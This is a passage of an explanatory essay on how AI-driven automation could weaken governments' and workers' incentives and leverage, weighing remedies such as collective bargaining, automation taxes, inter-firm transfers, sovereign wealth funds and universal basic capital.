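*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies a similar argument to governments. Laine also wrote the earlier essay on capital and AI, under the name L Rudolf L, so the two sources are not independent. The argument has four steps.

1. Governments now depend on people's work for tax revenue and national strength.
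2. They therefore have a selfish reason to pay for schools and healthcare and to allow some freedom.
3. If AI does most of the work, revenue comes from AI companies and their owners instead.
4. Spending on ordinary people then brings the government little in return, and a government under pressure from rival states may cut it.

The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments because their rulers do not need a productive population. Frankel's *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* gives the example of Spain's American colonies, where gold and sugar made the colonies look more valuable than England's but encouraged rule by a small elite. The English colonies in North America had almost no gold and had to encourage private business, which served them better once industry arrived.

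Oil states vary too much for the comparison to be conclusive. *The Intelligence Curse* counts Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Norway as states that live mostly off resources, but Norway shares its oil wealth widely. The series treats a richer and more unequal Norway as the best outcome for a world without human labour. An online commenter on the series objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to show that good institutions alone explain their different outcomes.

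Norway is also a poor test of the theory, because its government has never had to decide how to treat a population whose work it did not need. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer match. Krugman (2026) says oil and gas wealth has deeply shaped the politics of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their citizens receive generous public services but have limited political power. People can evidently live comfortably on a resource they do not control, but that comfort depends on their rulers' decisions.

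AI also differs from oil because a company can build its next data centre in a country with lower taxes, while an oil field cannot move. A better model can make an older one almost worthless, so revenue from AI could be less dependable. Many countries would have no large AI company to tax.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) makes the strongest case against fatalism. Almost every developed country already supports people whose labour the market values little, including disabled people and especially the elderly, so governments clearly do not help people only in return for work. But most taxpayers expect to grow old, whereas rich owners may never expect to need a basic income.

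*The Intelligence Curse* draws partly on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* to argue that governments are unlikely to redistribute enough. Scheidel attributes past large falls in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would easily undo extreme inequality, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could tax the gains as they arise. Governments still depend heavily on taxes on pay, so they have a reason to act before most of that revenue disappears.

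### Protecting workers' leverage

Collective bargaining is the most direct remedy when employers use the threat of AI to hold down pay. After a strike in 2023, for example, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from using AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit.

The main objection is that higher pay makes replacing workers more attractive. In the seven-firm industry above, a 10% wage rise would lead firms to automate about 75% of jobs instead of 65%. A union could also protect its members by accepting fewer openings for young people. A deal at one firm also does nothing about the customers that its rivals lose.

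An industry-wide agreement might do better if the law made every firm follow it. *The AI Layoff Trap* rules out private agreements between firms because members would break voluntary ones and could not check whether rivals were keeping to binding ones. It does not consider agreements imposed by law. France often extends industry agreements to firms that did not sign them, and Hau's proposal to move some Danish pay bargaining above the workplace would also make bargaining less firm-by-firm. An industry agreement would still not bind foreign competitors.

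Making it easier to change jobs improves workers' outside options without a union. Banning non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining or starting a rival firm, would do this and help newcomers as well. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a court blocked it, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. That left the matter mainly to the states, including California, which has long refused to enforce most of these clauses.

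Employers object that they will train workers less if rivals can hire them away. A bigger limitation is that freedom to leave does little for workers when no other employer is hiring.

### Opening markets to newcomers

Newcomers need to be able to switch AI suppliers and to reach customers whose data is stored in an established firm's system. Interoperability rules can require companies to let their products work with rivals' products and let customers take their data with them. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to make switching easier and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027.

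A rule could also require an AI supplier to offer smaller firms the same models, at the same time and on the same terms, as its largest customers. This would stop a supplier with market power from choosing which of its customers win. But some restrictions have a good security reason, and the rule may lead suppliers to invest less. Price caps also need care, because a cap on the usage fee alone would lead the supplier to charge more for access, as Athey and Scott Morton show.

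Access rules do not help employees whose work AI can do, and may hurt them by making the AI cheaper. If the rules work as intended, they also bring in more firms, which worsens the excess automation described in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Governments that want both open markets and security for workers would need to combine access rules with other policies.

### Taxing automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose. In the seven-firm example, the tax is $30,000 per job and cuts automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the money on retraining. If displaced workers then found better jobs, the tax could fall.

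A tax on profits would not have this effect in the model. If the government takes 40% of a firm's profit, the choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it. A basic income would not directly change the choice either, though it would help people who lose their jobs.

A tax on automating jobs is hard to apply because automated jobs are hard to count. An established firm that cuts its staff from ten to three has replaced seven people, but a startup that began with three has replaced nobody. A tax on layoffs would therefore favour newcomers. A tax on all AI use would treat the two alike, but would also penalise AI that makes workers more valuable. Firms could avoid either tax by moving the work abroad. The best-known precedent, from South Korea in 2017, only reduced a tax break for investment in automation.

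US tax law favours replacing workers with software. An employer that replaces a $100,000 salary with software also saves $7,650 in payroll tax, and a 2025 law lets firms deduct the full cost of much new equipment immediately. Fornaro and Wolf suggest cutting taxes on labour or subsidising employment. Either would make workers cheaper to employ without cutting their pay, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

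Banerjee and Wang propose a transfer between firms that costs the government nothing. Suppose, in the terms of their example, that a quarter of firms still have teams and the aim is to make keeping a team worth $210,000 more. Each firm without a team would pay $52,500, and each firm with one would receive $157,500. The payments would stop once every firm had a team again.

Carmakers already make similar payments under rules in California and China. Those that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more, and Tesla earned $6.5 billion from selling such credits between 2023 and 2025. But regulators can count electric cars much more easily than they can tell if a team does real work or exists to collect the payment. And if automating is profitable regardless of what other firms do, firms would automate again once the transfer ended.

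### Sharing the capital

If capital came to earn most income, better bargaining and easier entry would not be enough to spread the gains. Trammell and Ho classify proposals for sharing that income by how much control they give people over the capital.

| Proposal | What people get | Their control over capital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever owners decide to give | None | Owners can stop |
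| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Only through voting on laws and taxes | A later government can cut it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from assets the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder for them | The state may misuse the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves | People may sell or invest badly |
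| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Assets they can direct or shut down | Direct | Sabotage or accidents |

Another proposal, universal basic services, would provide necessities such as food and housing for free. It would give people the least choice over what they receive, since a basic income lets them decide what to buy.

If a company moves abroad, the government might lose the tax that paid for cash transfers, but people who held shares would still receive their dividends. Kill switches go further and are meant to recreate the power of a strike. Trammell and Ho include them mainly to show how far control could go, and acknowledge that a badly designed switch on essential infrastructure would be very dangerous.

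The main objection to giving people capital instead of a basic income is that they could use the income to buy capital themselves. Trammell and Ho give three possible replies. People might save too little. Spreading ownership might protect everyone, not just those who receive the shares, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can buy into private companies that they cannot reach.

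Alaska's publicly owned oil fund pays residents a cash dividend, while Norway's supports public services. Both save income from a resource that the state could tax or own from the start. A government that wanted a similar stake in AI would have to buy shares, collect taxes in shares, or demand shares in return for resources such as land, energy or public research. If it waited until AI earned most income, the shares would probably cost far more and their owners would be better able to resist.

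The United States has begun a small version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the child normally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. If the money grows by 7% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $3,400 by then. At a 4% yield, that would pay about $135 a year, far too little to give anyone a real alternative to working.
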